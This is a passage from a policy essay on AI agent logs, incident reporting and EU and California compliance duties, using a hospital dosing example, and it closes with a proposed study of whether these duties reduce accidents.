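Reading the records takes much more work than keeping them. At 2,000 records a day, examining only 1% of them for 15 minutes each would take staff five hours a day. OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, which they can check later without delaying each step, but somebody still has to read it.

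Logs also create a new target for thieves. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of Google's guidance, logs can hold sensitive inputs and settings and need protection of their own. In the hospital, three suppliers might each keep a copy of the same patient's history. The hospital could instead hold the data once and let the suppliers log only a reference and a hash. That would limit the damage from a theft, but suppliers would need the hospital's help to investigate a fault.

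Trade secrets are harder to protect. An agent's instructions and reasoning may reveal how its supplier built it, but they are often what an investigator needs most. When the AI Office investigates a company, the EU rules let the company see the file on terms that protect other firms' business secrets. A hospital in a dispute with its supplier has no similar procedure under these rules and has to rely on its contract.

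Compliance costs weigh most on small companies, which have fewer staff to write documentation. The Digital Omnibus lets small and medium-sized suppliers use a simplified form and makes some management duties less strict for smaller companies, but they must still provide the level of protection the act requires. This limit matters because a small supplier's dosing agent can harm a patient as badly as a large one's.

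### Whether the duties reduce accidents

The EU's requirements for high-risk systems have not begun to apply, so nobody can yet have measured their effect on accidents. California's reporting rules have been in force for less than a year. The European Commission expects incident reports to detect risks early, ensure accountability and enable quick action (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but whether they do depends on how authorities and companies use them. Bengio and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. If so, legal duties could help even without better technology, but this argument rests on a judgement about past cases rather than a measurement of any law's effect.

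The number of reports will be a poor measure of success. Suppose hospitals have 100 harmful AI errors a year and report 10% of them. If a new law halves the errors and raises the share reported to 50%, the authority receives 25 reports instead of 10, and the law appears to have made matters worse. Reports can also fall when errors have not, if companies learn to define incidents narrowly.

A better study would use outcomes that hospitals record whether or not AI was involved, such as overdoses confirmed by blood tests. Researchers could use the EU's staggered deadlines, since some systems must comply in December 2027 and others eight months later. The two groups of systems do different work, so researchers would have to compare the change in each group's error rate, starting before the first deadline. Hospitals that want to contribute would need to begin recording those errors now.
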